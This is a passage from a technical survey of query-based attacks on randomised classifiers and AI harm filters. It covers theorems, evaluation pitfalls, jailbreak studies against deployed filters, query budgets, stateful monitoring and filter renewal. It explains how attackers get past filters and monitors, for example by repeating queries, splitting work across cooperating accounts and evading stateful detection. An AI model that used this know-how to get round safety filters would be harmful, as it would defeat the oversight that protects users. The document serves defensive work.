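Some theorems favour the defender. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) proves a lower bound on the number of queries needed to attack a classifier trained with secret random choices. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the training method, the distribution of the data and the correct label of every input. The attacker does not know which training examples the builder used or any random choices made during training.

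After asking q yes-or-no questions, the attacker must commit to a plan that alters each input by no more than a fixed distance. The plan succeeds if it causes at least half as many errors as the best plan available to an attacker who knows the classifier fully.

The proof counts the possible plans. There are at most 2^q sequences of answers, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q plans. Suppose each plan works against at most a share P of the classifiers that training could have produced. Together, the plans then work against at most 2^q × P of them. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, the attacker needs

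q ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / P).

If P is one in a million and the attacker wants to succeed 99% of the time, the bound is 20 queries. Guaranteeing a thousand queries would require P to be about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Shared blind spots weaken the bound. If one plan fools 30% of the possible classifiers, the guarantee falls to two queries, and if one plan fools 99% of them, it falls to zero.

Głuch and Urbanke conclude that a classifier is safer when its decision boundary has high entropy, meaning the boundary is hard to predict from the training method alone. Their best example is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. They study data on two parallel line segments, where each stretch of the boundary depends only on nearby training examples. Learning about one stretch reveals almost nothing about the others, so the number of queries an attacker needs grows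 at least in proportion to the number of training examples.

A linear classifier for the same data would be much easier to attack. The attacker could find two points on the boundary by binary search and draw the line through them. This would take the same number of queries however many examples the builder used.

A small neural network falls between the two. Głuch and Urbanke consider points on two concentric spheres in d dimensions and a network whose boundary is an ellipsoid. In an earlier experiment with d = 500 and an inner sphere of radius 1, such a network had an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰ on ordinary points, yet moving points by about 0.18 could cause errors for half of them. For a simplified version of the network's errors, they prove that an attack needs on the order of d queries. They expect about d² to be enough, because roughly that many numbers describe an ellipsoid.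 Ignoring constants, these are 500 and 250,000 queries for d = 500.

Greater accuracy can also help the defender. Let δ be the error rate on ordinary inputs and η the share of inputs on which an attacker with full knowledge could cause an error. Głuch and Urbanke prove that an attacker needs at least log₂(η / (3Cδ)) queries, provided that for every input on or near the data, a newly trained classifier is wrong with probability at most Cδ, where C is a constant. With η = 0.5, C = 1 and δ at one in a million, the minimum is 18 queries. Reducing δ to one in a billion raises it to 28.

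For sketches, by contrast, requiring greater accuracy makes the attack easier, because accurate answers reveal more about the sketch's hidden matrix. This is consistent with the classifier result, where greater accuracy leaves an attacker fewer errors to find. But the classifier result assumes that no input near the data fools most of the classifiers that training could produce. The defender of a harm filter would need to check the same assumption about blind spots.

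Głuch and Urbanke also describe a defence that adds randomness to any accurate classifier and at most doubles its error rate. It withstands at least on the order of s / (√d × r) queries, where s is the distance between the two classes and r is the largest change the attacker may make. With d = 10,000, the defence is guaranteed to withstand ten queries only if each change is at most about a thousandth of the distance between the classes.

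These results do not cover the usual attack on a harm filter. An attacker who rewords a request is not limited to small numerical changes, can test each version before using it, and needs only one to pass. Głuch and Urbanke's attacker must cause errors across a large share of the vulnerable inputs, which may take many more queries than finding a single error. Their work gives builders a reason to make a filter's boundary hard to predict, but a randomised filter gains this protection only if its random choices change which harmful texts get through.

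### Conditions and verdicts

| Condition | Does a harm filter meet it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear compression | It is fixed between updates, but only parts of it are linear | There is no sketch dimension from which to calculate a query count |
| Freely chosen real vectors | No for text, nearly for images | The noise used in the sketch attacks has no direct equivalent in words |
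| A correct answer the attacker can compute | Only in clear cases | The attacker cannot measure an overall error rate but can recognise a harmful request that passes |
| Accuracy on the attacker's own queries | Only when they resemble ordinary requests | The filter can afford to misjudge nonsense, but not honest borderline questions |
| Failures forced by missing information | Not in general | Filters do fail, but no formula gives the number or location of their errors |
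| Every answer seen, at no penalty | The operator decides | Limits and monitoring can stop an attack that the theorems would allow to continue |
| Independent copies that err on different inputs, which the voting and median defences need | Doubtful | Extra copies may repeat the same error, and new noise will not remove it |
| Answers correct more than half the time on every input, which the general theorem on noisy answers needs | Often not near the threshold | Where it holds, noise delays learning by a limited factor, if the attacker has a method for learning that type of classifier |
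| No single plan that fools many possible classifiers, which Głuch and Urbanke need for a strong guarantee | Unknown | If such a plan exists, the guaranteed number of queries may be close to zero |

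## Testing a randomised classifier, and what tests have found

No theorem gives the number of queries that a randomised harm filter can withstand, so anyone who needs that number has to measure it. But tests of randomised classifiers have often made them look safer than they are, because the noise misleads testers as well as attackers.

Nearly all the published measurements come from image classifiers. The attacker changes an image slightly, within a fixed limit, and succeeds if the classifier then mislabels it. Researchers report either the attack success rate or the accuracy under attack, which is the share of images the classifier still labels correctly.

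### Why randomness misleads testers

Testers often give themselves full access to the model and compute its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input affects the output most. If the classifier draws new noise every time, the gradient changes too, and a search that follows it may miss misclassified images close to the original. Testers usually correct for this by averaging the gradient over many draws.

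Testers made this mistake with defences that clean up each image using a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), a more thorough evaluation later showed that researchers had overestimated how much these defences help. A reliable test can also take a lot of computation. In *ADBM* (2024), testing one such defence took 400,000 runs of the noise-removing network for a single image.

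*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two further problems. Testers can check a suspiciously good result with attacks that use only the classifier's answers, not its gradients, but noise weakens those attacks too. Each kind of randomness may also need its own attack, so a standard set of attacks can miss a real weakness.

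Testers can run a simpler check on a classifier that has no randomness. They exhaustively search a small slice of the space around an image, then see whether a gradient search finds the same errors. Lucas and colleagues tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that other researchers had already broken. The defence had made errors harder for a gradient search to find, but had not made them rare. The exhaustive search found 95% of the images known to be vulnerable, while a single gradient search found 63%, compared with 98% and 92% for an undefended classifier.

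Testing software can make a randomised defence look stronger than it is. AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, includes a version for randomised defences. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports that this version accepts an altered image as soon as the classifier gets it wrong once. That error may have come from an unusual random draw, in which case the classifier will usually get the image right next time. The paper proposes classifying each candidate image 20 times and keeping the one that causes the most errors.

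### A protocol for harm filters

The tester should know the filter's full design, including the training method, the size of the noise, where the filter adds it, and when it draws new randomness. The builder should withhold only the current keys, seeds and randomly chosen parameters. An attacker may learn the design from a publication or a former employee, and the operator can replace a key much more easily than a design. If the filter relies on secrets drawn once, the tester should attack several independently drawn versions and report the worst result as well as the average.

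Since retrying alone can get a text past fresh noise, the results should include the share of harmful texts that pass on the first try and the share that pass at least once in, say, 20 or 100 tries. The tester should also resend every text that passed. Suppose a filter blocks each of 1,000 harmful texts 95% of the time. About 50 will pass on the first try, but each of them has only a 5% chance of passing again. These texts should still count as failures because the filter let them through, but they shouldn't be reported as reliable ways for other attackers to get past it.

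The tester should then compare the randomised filter with the same filter without randomness, at equal false-positive rates. Noise can change how many harmless requests a filter blocks, and a filter that blocks more of everything also blocks more attacks. If the filter blocks 0.1% of harmless requests without noise and 0.3% with it, the tester should lower the noiseless version's threshold until it also blocks 0.3%. Otherwise the tester may attribute to randomness an improvement that a stricter threshold would also have produced.

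Another option is to keep the noise but use the same draw for every query. On average over possible draws, this version blocks the same share of harmless requests on a single try as the version that redraws the noise for each query, so the threshold can stay the same. Each version should face the attack that works best against it, with the same number of queries.

False-positive rates are usually so low that measuring them takes a large sample. If a filter blocks 5 of 10,000 harmless requests, the rate is 0.05%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.016% to 0.12%. With 50 blocks in 100,000 requests, the interval narrows to between 0.037% and 0.066%.

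Attack results need confidence intervals too. If none of 100 harmful texts gets through, the true rate could still be 3%, since a filter that lets through 3% of such texts would block all 100 about 5% of the time. Sending each text 20 times isn't equivalent to testing 2,000 different texts, because the repeats only measure how the filter treats the same 100.

A confidence interval also applies only to the kinds of prompt in the test. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate model was right 85.3% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 83.4% to 87.1%. But its accuracy was 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks and only 33.8% on new ones, far below that interval.

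Testers should report the number of queries, including repeats, with every result. A defence that withstands 10,000 queries may not withstand 200,000, and the best attack may differ between the two.

### Defences with their randomness fixed

Lucas and colleagues compared three randomised image defences with versions that reuse the same noise. One defence was randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes.

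When an attacker resubmitted the same image, the fixed version's accuracy stayed constant, while the randomised version's fell with every further try. This happened at every vote size tested, including the 100 copies in the original design.

They then attacked both versions using the models' gradients. With about five or more copies per vote, the two had the same accuracy under attack. A second defence, which adds noise to the image and then refines it, also performed almost the same whether or not the noise was fixed. The protection therefore seems to come from the voting and the refinement, which work without fresh random draws.

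The results for the third defence, DiffPure, are less clear. It adds noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, ideally along with the attacker's changes. Accuracy under attack was 67% when the noise was always the same, 83% when it alternated between two patterns, and 88% when it was fully random. Alternating among three patterns worked as well as full randomness.

Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the cleaning. But the difference of 21 percentage points is large, and the test doesn't show how much of it is real protection. Three fixed patterns leave an attacker little to guess, so an attack designed around them might remove part of the advantage.

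They recommend avoiding randomness where possible and also testing a deterministic version of any defence that uses it. They accept earlier evidence that randomness helps against attackers who see only the answers. Most attackers of a harm filter see only its answers, so tests of black-box attacks are more relevant.

### Noise added to the input

The 2021 experiments by Qin and colleagues and by Byun and colleagues, which added random noise to every pixel, are black-box tests of this kind. Qin and colleagues also analysed how the protection depends on the ratio between the defender's noise, ν, and the attacker's own trial changes, μ. For attacks that estimate a gradient from scores, they derived an upper bound on the expected number of queries that is proportional to

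(ν/μ + √2/2)².

When the two are equal, the bound is about six times what it would be without noise, and when the defender's noise is 20 times larger, it is about 860 times what it would be without noise.

An attacker can reduce the ratio by making larger trial changes. In one test on CIFAR-10 with ν and μ both at 0.01, the attack almost never failed. But larger changes also make the measurements less precise. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the same attack's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%. The defender can respond by adding more noise, but this causes more errors on ordinary images.

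The formula doesn't guarantee any protection, because it gives an upper bound on the number of queries the attack needs, and a defender needs a lower bound. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) make this objection in *Dashed Line Defense* and add that the analysis assumes the model's output changes more smoothly than is realistic.

Qin and colleagues also tested attackers who average repeated answers. With the total fixed at 10,000 queries, averaging ten answers reduced the failure rate of Square Attack, a strong attack that uses scores, from 30.1% to 12.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.3% to 17.1% on ImageNet. Another attack's failure rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 72.0% to 79.3% with averaging, because the repeats left it fewer queries for new images.

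The researchers then tuned each attack, including how many answers it averaged. Against an ordinary ImageNet classifier with noise, the tuned Square Attack failed only 10.1% of the time. Noise helped more when they had trained the classifier on attacked images, raising the attack's failure rate from 15.9% to 38.6%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 61.6% to 58.2%.

All these attackers saw scores, which reveal much more than a harm filter's one-bit answer. Byun and colleagues also tested attackers who saw only the predicted label. On CIFAR-10, one such attack succeeded on 89.2% of images within 10,000 queries without a defence, and on 22.7% with noise of 0.01. The table shows what happened when the attacker had more queries and took the most common answer from several repeats of a query.

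| Total queries per image | Success without repeats | Best success with repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% |
| 100,000 | 30.1% | 34.9% |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | 46.6% |

Byun and colleagues point out that repeating queries can hurt an attacker who has a limited number of them. This is true at 10,000 queries, but at 200,000 repeating raises the success rate by half, which a test that stopped at 10,000 would have missed.

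These are among the image results closest to a harm filter's situation, but the labels came from ten classes and the attacker could adjust every pixel finely. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulated a randomised detector with two classes, malicious and legitimate. The randomness misled attackers who ignored it, but attackers who repeated their probes and discarded those with inconsistent answers increased their effective attack rate by 16.7%.

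Noise gives less protection against attackers who use more than the classifier's answers. Byun and colleagues tried an attack that also used gradients from similar models, and found that noise alone could not stop it. Combining the noise with training on attacked images reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 42.4% at 20,000 queries.

*PuriDefense* (2024) offers evidence in favour of randomness. Its randomised method of cleaning up images had the highest accuracy under several attacks on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 2,500 queries. DISCO, a deterministic cleaning method, did worse against Square Attack than no defence at all, so removing randomness doesn't in itself make a defence safe. But these are two different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of randomness, as comparing PuriDefense with a fixed-noise version of itself would.

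### Defences that distort the scores

Some defences change only the scores returned with the predicted label. One, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA, 2022), distorts the scores so that an attacker who tries to improve them moves in the wrong direction. Fu and colleagues tested two versions of AAA against attackers who accounted for the distortion.

They used 1,000 ImageNet images for each classifier, with up to 2,500 queries per image. The attacks were the standard Square Attack and three modified versions. The table gives the accuracy under attack for one of the classifiers, RegNet-Y:

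| Defence | Standard attack | Worst of the four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Random noise of 0.02 on the input | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| AAA-sine | 61.7% | 41.5% |
| AAA-linear | 79.9% | 17.5% |
| Dashed Line Defense, deterministic | 76.4% | 66.3% |
| Dashed Line Defense, randomised | 76.9% | 66.6% |

AAA-linear looks like the best defence under the standard attack, but it is the worst of the five once the attacker adapts. Its designers had already created AAA-sine to fix this weakness, but AAA-sine also lost 20 percentage points. With 1,000 images, sampling error is only about 3 points either way. Fu and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the results don't show how much the attacks vary between runs.

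The paper's own method, Dashed Line Defense, applies one of two distortions to each score, so an apparent improvement may be real or false. The deterministic version uses the score to choose the distortion, while the randomised version makes a new random choice for every query.

Fu and colleagues warn against using the randomised version, because someone who repeats a query will soon see both distortions and can tell which is which. They calculate that seeing both takes five queries on average if the two are equally likely. The correct figure is three, because the first query shows one distortion and the other takes two more on average. Either way, the attacker can get round the defence with a few times as many queries.

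The table doesn't show this weakness because none of the four attacks repeats queries to separate the distortions. The two versions therefore appear equally strong, although their designers know one is easier to defeat.

A theorem in the same paper could also mislead someone choosing a defence. Under certain conditions, the standard attack has an exponentially small chance of beating the randomised version, even with unlimited queries. But the theorem doesn't cover attackers who repeat queries. In the experiment, even the standard attack succeeded on 23.1% of images, so for many of those images either the conditions failed or the bound was weak.

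In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) proposed another deterministic defence. It changes the scores, but not the predicted label, so that the gradient an attacker estimates points away from the useful direction. This adds about 15% to the classifier's running time.

Javeri and colleagues argue that averaging can remove random noise but not a fixed bias. They mathematically analyse a system that randomly returns either the true scores or altered ones, and conclude that the protection is strongest when the system always returns the altered scores.

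Tests of the defence used 1,000 images, with at most 1,000 queries per image. For ViT-B/16, an ImageNet classifier, the better of two adaptive attacks succeeded 30.1% of the time. The corresponding figures were 36.2% for a defence that multiplies the scores by a random factor and 40.5% for AAA-sine.

However, the ordinary Square Attack succeeded against gradient confusion 33.8% of the time, more often than either adaptive attack. One adaptive attack averages ten answers to the same query, which doesn't help when all ten are identical. The other came from earlier work on a different defence. An attack designed for gradient confusion might do better, since an attacker who knows how a fixed bias arises can try to correct for it, as Fu and colleagues did with AAA.

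If 33.8% is taken as the worst case, the advantage over random scaling is 2.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance with 1,000 images. The advantage over AAA-sine is 6.7 points, which is probably real.

These score defences offer little to a harm filter that returns only "blocked" or "allowed", because such a filter already hides its scores and neither dashed lines nor gradient confusion changes the decision. Fu and colleagues say their method "neither helps nor harms" against attacks that use only labels.

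### Tests on language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences for language models, with success rates above 90% against most of the defences. In 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that automated search using one-bit answers had succeeded against filters deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI, after about 660,000 and 800,000 queries respectively, on accounts exempt from bans.

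Neither result isolates the effect of randomness, because neither compares the same filter with and without it at equal false-positive rates. There appears to be no published test of a randomised harm filter in commercial use, so nobody outside the companies knows whether adding noise would raise or lower those query counts.

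## Setting a query budget and renewing the filter

Operators can control how many answers an attacker gets from a harm filter, even though they cannot prove how many it can safely give. A query budget is the number of answers a filter may give before the operator must renew it or stop access. Automated attacks on commercial filters have needed hundreds of thousands of queries, so an enforced budget could stop them.

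### What the budget has to count

In the streaming theorems, the query count is the number of adaptive queries that one fixed hidden object answers. For a harm filter, that object is the trained model plus any secret choices that stay the same between queries. The number of users makes no difference, because two people who share their results learn as much as one person who sent all the queries. Everyone who might be cooperating therefore has to share one budget.

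The count must also cover every copy of the filter, as it must for servers that share a sketch. A company that uses one filter in a chat app, a coding tool and an API needs a single count for all three.

Linking one person's queries across products can be difficult. In its guide *Safety checks*, OpenAI asks developers to send a stable identifier for each end user. The identifiers don't carry over between programming interfaces, so developers have to send the same one to each.

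Repeats of identical text need not count against the budget if the filter always answers them the same way. An attacker also learns little from an answer they could have predicted, such as a block on an openly dangerous request. Answers to borderline texts usually reveal more, and the operator can recognise these texts by their scores. The operator could count only queries that score near the threshold, but no theorem establishes how near they must be, and answers to other queries may still help an attacker who is just starting to search.

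If a service that answers 10 million requests a day counted every one against a budget of one million, ordinary traffic would use up the budget in under two and a half hours. The operator therefore has to estimate which answers a single attacker, or a group working together, could have collected.

### An invented example

Suppose a filter is safe for one million informative answers and the service limits each account to 1,000 queries a day. Both numbers are invented, and the example assumes every query the attacker sends is informative.

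| Cooperating accounts | Answers per day | Time to reach one million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 days |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100 days |
| 100 | 100,000 | 10 days |

Renewing the filter every six months would protect an operator against an attacker with one account, but not against an attacker with ten. To make an attack with 100 accounts take 100 days, the operator would have to cut the limit to 100 queries a day per account, which many honest users would exceed.

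Some groups have used far more than 100 accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. That is about 670 exchanges per account over the whole period, so a daily limit of 1,000 per account would hardly have slowed them. They were copying the model, not probing its filter, but 24,000 accounts could use up the budget in this example in an hour.

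### Why nobody knows the safe number

A text filter has no sketch dimension from which to calculate a query limit, and tests can only show that a budget is too high. If an attack succeeds after 660,000 queries, a budget of one million was too high for that filter. A failed attack doesn't show that the budget is safe, because a better attack might still succeed.

The safe number of queries also depends on what the attacker already knows, and it may be zero. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) discusses "zero-query" attacks, which an attacker prepares on a separate model and then uses on the real one. No query budget can prevent these attacks, and they are more likely to work when the two models share blind spots.

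An operator still needs a working figure for the budget. One option is to take the fewest queries any tester has needed to defeat the filter and divide by a safety margin. If that number is 660,000 and the margin is ten, the budget is 66,000 queries, which 100 accounts making 1,000 queries a day each could use up in about 16 hours. The operator has to choose the margin by judgement, because no theory predicts how much better the next attack will be.

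### Rate limits, suspensions and less informative answers

A rate limit slows an attack, but it also restricts honest users who send many requests. This especially affects business customers, because an app with 5,000 users who each make 20 requests a day sends 100,000 requests a day from one account. The limit therefore has to apply to each end user, and the operator has to trust the app's developer to tell them apart.

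Suspending accounts after repeated blocks reduces how many answers an attacker can collect from each account. Suppose the operator suspends an account after five blocks. An attacker who probes near the threshold and is blocked half the time gets about ten answers per account, so a million answers would take about 100,000 accounts. But if the filter wrongly blocks 5% of a toxicologist's questions, the toxicologist loses their account after about 100 questions.

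OpenAI's guide describes a gradual version of this. If a customer organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to GPT-5. In clear cases it blocks an individual end user instead, and it currently cannot reverse such a block. It also asks developers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts.

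In its rules on cybersecurity requests, OpenAI warns that it may temporarily cut off an entire organisation over one user's behaviour if the developer has not supplied user identifiers. With identifiers, it can suspend only that user, after warnings and a human review.

Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* gives some idea of how often suspensions are mistaken. Between July and December 2025, banned users filed about 52,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned about 1,700 bans, or 3% of the number of appeals. These figures cover all policy violations. They don't give the rate of wrongful bans, because some wrongly banned users never appeal and reviewers may reject valid appeals.

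The operator can also make each answer less informative. OpenAI sometimes holds back a reply while it runs extra checks, and shows nothing if the reply fails them, so the user can't see where in the reply the filter would have stopped. The delay also slows an attacker who has to wait for each answer before choosing the next query, but honest users have to wait too. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a notice of such a check does not in itself mean the user broke a rule.

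A vague message hides more, such as whether the filter blocked the request or the model refused it. Chen and colleagues suggest delaying a ban for a random number of queries so that the attacker can't tell which query led to it. But honest users need clear messages to correct or challenge a mistake. OpenAI's help page asks people who report a wrongful block to include the exact safety message and the request's ID.

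The same page advises users to try a narrower request if a permitted one gets no reply. This is sensible advice, but someone who follows it sends a series of similar, borderline requests, as an attacker would. Suspending accounts for repeated blocks may therefore punish users for following the company's advice.

### Monitoring queries together

Stateful monitoring analyses each query together with earlier ones, so it can detect a search even when no single query looks suspicious. Researchers first developed it for image classifiers. An attacker searching for a misclassified image typically sends thousands of slightly different versions of one picture, which ordinary users rarely do.

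The system by Chen and colleagues keeps a history of each user's images. A neural network turns every image into a short list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. For each new image, the system measures the average distance to the user's 50 most similar earlier images, and flags the new one if that distance is below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the system would flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

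In tests of the detection system, one attack needed about 325,000 queries and set off 6,377 detections. Another needed about 14,700 queries and set off 288. Both set off about one detection every 51 queries, which is close to the maximum rate, because the system needs 50 earlier images for comparison and clears the history after each detection. If the operator closed the account after each detection, the second attack would take nearly 300 accounts. Versions of the first attack with disguised queries still set off at least 100 detections on average.

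A false-positive rate of 0.1% is too high for closing accounts automatically. If errors are independent, a user who sends 1,000 ordinary images has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate.

Keeping a separate history for each user also gives every new account about 50 answers before its first detection. At that rate, reaching the invented budget of one million answers would take 20,000 accounts. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a single network reselling access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

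*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each new image with earlier ones from all users. It reduces the image to a small set of hashes, short codes that don't reveal the image, and rejects the image if enough of its hashes match those of an earlier one. Comparing across users assumes that an attacker who loses one account will carry on with another and keep the results.

Blacklight detected most of the attacks within two to six queries, but it took just under 40 on average to detect an attack that starts from a different picture. For the other attacks, Blacklight caught more than 90% of all the queries, while the earlier system by Chen and colleagues caught fewer than 2%. When attackers continued after being detected, they succeeded 0% of the time against Blacklight and 78–100% of the time against the earlier system.

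The operator can't store every query forever, so Li and colleagues suggest clearing the history every day or two. With daily clearing, an attacker could avoid matches by sending one version of a picture per day, but 10,000 versions would take 27 years. Extra accounts would not shorten this, because the system compares queries from all accounts. They would help an attacker get around the per-account limit in the invented example.

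A looser similarity threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest queries. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of stateful defenses. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an attack designed to evade stateful detection fooled an image classifier, but only by adding a lot of visible noise.

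Text is harder to monitor in this way. Thousands of students may ask almost the same chemistry question in the same week, and two versions of a harmful request may have few words in common. A monitor therefore has to compare requests by meaning, then determine whether a group of similar requests is harmful or just popular.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that does this across accounts. It was designed for attackers who divide a harmful task among many accounts so that each part looks harmless. An ordinary monitor first scores each request, and the system then groups it with similar requests from all users. If the highest scores in a group add up to more than a set threshold, a language model reads the related conversations together. Several moderately suspicious requests can therefore trigger a review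 even if none would alone.

In simulated traffic, the monitor caught these attacks about 30% earlier than standard monitors and added almost no delay to about 99% of requests. After two months of red teaming, Brown and colleagues found that the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused versions of the same prompt on different accounts. Such reuse is one way to recognise accounts that work together, which matters for a query budget.

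However, the simulations had at most about 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. On a large public service, harmful conversations are probably much rarer than one in a hundred. The results therefore support monitoring across accounts but don't show how well it would work at that scale.

Two later studies examined the limits of such monitoring. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) concluded that if a service can't link an attacker's accounts and the attacker can retry, even an ideal monitor can't keep both successful attacks and wrongful blocks rare. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, November 2026) concluded that grouping similar queries stops existing automated attacks on language models, but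 that attackers can adapt.

If the operator can't reliably link accounts, it can make them more expensive to replace. Suppose a new account costs an attacker $5. A million answers then cost $5,000 if each account yields 1,000 before the operator closes it, and $100,000 if each yields 50. The operator can raise the price of an account by requiring a payment card, a phone number or proof of identity, but this excludes some honest users and makes anonymous use harder.

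### Replacing the filter instead of the noise

Renewing the filter means replacing its internal representation, the trained part that determines which texts it can tell apart. Changing only the noise on its answers does much less. If the operator gives a filter with keyed noise a new key every week, the noise on each text changes but the underlying scores don't. An attacker's knowledge of the old noise becomes useless, but if they discovered in the first week that a certain kind of request scores low, they can still use that in the second.

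With sketches, an independently drawn matrix restarts the count completely, because nothing an attacker learned about the old one helps against it.

Cohen and Stemmer suggest a similar approach for larger models that contain a fixed compressive part. The operator would periodically replace that part while keeping predictions accurate on the inputs the model is meant for. The new part would retain different information, which could make what an attacker learned from earlier answers less useful. They propose studying this alongside adding noise to the answers, which could be combined with it, but they don't say how often to replace the part.

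A retrained harm filter is not independent of the old one in the way that a new random matrix is. Chen and colleagues note that models can share blind spots even when their training data differ, so retraining on similar examples may leave many of the same harmful texts unblocked.

The operator can measure how much carries over by saving the harmful texts that passed the old filter and testing the new one on them. The operator must keep some of these texts out of the new filter's training data, or the test will only show that the filter has learned those examples.

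Renewing the filter can leave an attacker with a working text even if each old text is unlikely to pass the new filter. Suppose an attacker has ten texts that passed the old filter, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing the new one. The chance that at least one passes is about 40%. If each text has a 30% chance, the chance that at least one passes is about 97%.

To reduce the carry-over, the builder has to change something that caused the errors, such as the training examples, the written rules or the underlying language model. This takes more work than retraining with a new seed, and it can introduce new errors for honest users. For example, the new filter may block a question that the old one allowed for months. The operator therefore has to measure the false-positive rate again for each version, which can take tens of thousands of harmless requests.

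The operator also has to replace the old filter on every server, because attackers can keep querying any copy that is still running. Alternating between several filters does not restart the count. Three independent filters that are each safe for a million answers allow three million in total, however often the operator switches between them.

In the invented example, an attacker with 100 accounts would force the operator to renew the filter at least every ten days. With 24,000 accounts, the interval would be an hour, which is too short to train and test a filter properly. Therefore, renewal can work only if the operator also limits how many answers cooperating accounts can collect.

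### A predictor that answers without end

*Private Everlasting Prediction* (Naor, Nissim and colleagues, 2023) studies a formal model of a classifier that answers an endless series of queries by repeatedly renewing itself. The classifier must protect both its training examples and the queries with differential privacy, even against someone who chooses each query after seeing earlier answers.

Naor and colleagues first proved a limit on classifiers that rely only on their original training data. If such a classifier could answer queries forever, the same data would be enough to publish a complete rule without compromising privacy. No amount of data is enough to publish such a rule for some simple tasks, such as learning a threshold on an infinite range of numbers. A classifier that answers queries on these tasks forever therefore has to keep updating its rule with new information, which their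 method takes from the queries.

Suppose training one classifier takes 100 examples and the operator starts with 100,000 labelled examples. Ignoring constants, the first round has these steps:

1. The system divides the examples into 1,000 groups and trains a classifier on each.
2. It answers each query with a majority vote of the 1,000 classifiers, adding enough noise to protect individual examples. The number of answers it can give grows with the square of the number of classifiers, so it can give about a million.
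3. It relabels the million queries so that their labels are consistent with a single rule.
4. It discards the old classifiers and uses the relabelled queries to train 10,000 new ones, which can answer about 100 million queries in the next round.

The process must start with enough examples, and the break-even point here is 10,000. With 5,000, the system could train only 50 classifiers and answer about 2,500 queries. It would finish the round with fewer examples than it began with, and each later round would be smaller still.

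Stemmer (2024), in *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction*, explains why some answers use much more of the budget than others. When nearly all the classifiers agree, the answer depends little on any one training example, so it uses almost none of the budget. If the classifiers disagree on 1% of ordinary queries, a budget of a million contested answers lasts about 100 million queries. An attacker can remove this advantage by sending only queries on which the classifiers disagree.

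Attackers can also damage the next round, because the system trains on their queries. The original accuracy guarantee holds only if every query comes from the same source as the training data. Stemmer warns that a few unusual queries could make the system useless for everyone. Naor and colleagues note that the system could learn from fresh unlabelled examples instead of queries, which might avoid this problem.

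Stemmer's version needs only some of the queries to be honest. If a fraction γ of them are honest and the permitted error rate is α, the general method needs about 1/(αγ) times as many initial examples as the original. With α = 1% and half the queries honest, that is 200 times as many. For some simple rules, such as whether a point lies inside a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, protection against dishonest queries requires far fewer extra examples. Stemmer also relaxes the privacy definition so that the number of initial examples no longer depends on how many queries the system answers.

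These results show that endless renewal is possible in principle, but they don't provide a harm filter. They protect the training examples but don't hide where the classifier makes errors, and Stemmer's guarantee explicitly doesn't cover accuracy on an attacker's queries. A low average error is also not enough, because if one ordinary request in 10,000 is harmful, a filter that allows every harmful request is wrong only 0.01% of the time.

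The theorems also assume that some rule in a known class labels every input correctly, which nobody can assume for harm. Without such a rule, the new classifiers could repeat the old ones' errors, because the old classifiers' answers help determine the new labels. An operator who renewed a harm filter in this way would need people, or some other independent source, to keep supplying correct labels.

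### Signs that the budget or schedule is failing

The clearest sign that the budget is too high for the filter is a successful attack that used fewer queries than the budget allows. The operator can look for such attacks before real attackers find them by having testers attack each new version and record how many queries they needed. If the budget is 66,000 and a tester succeeds after 20,000, the operator has to lower the budget or replace the filter, even if nobody has seen a real attack.

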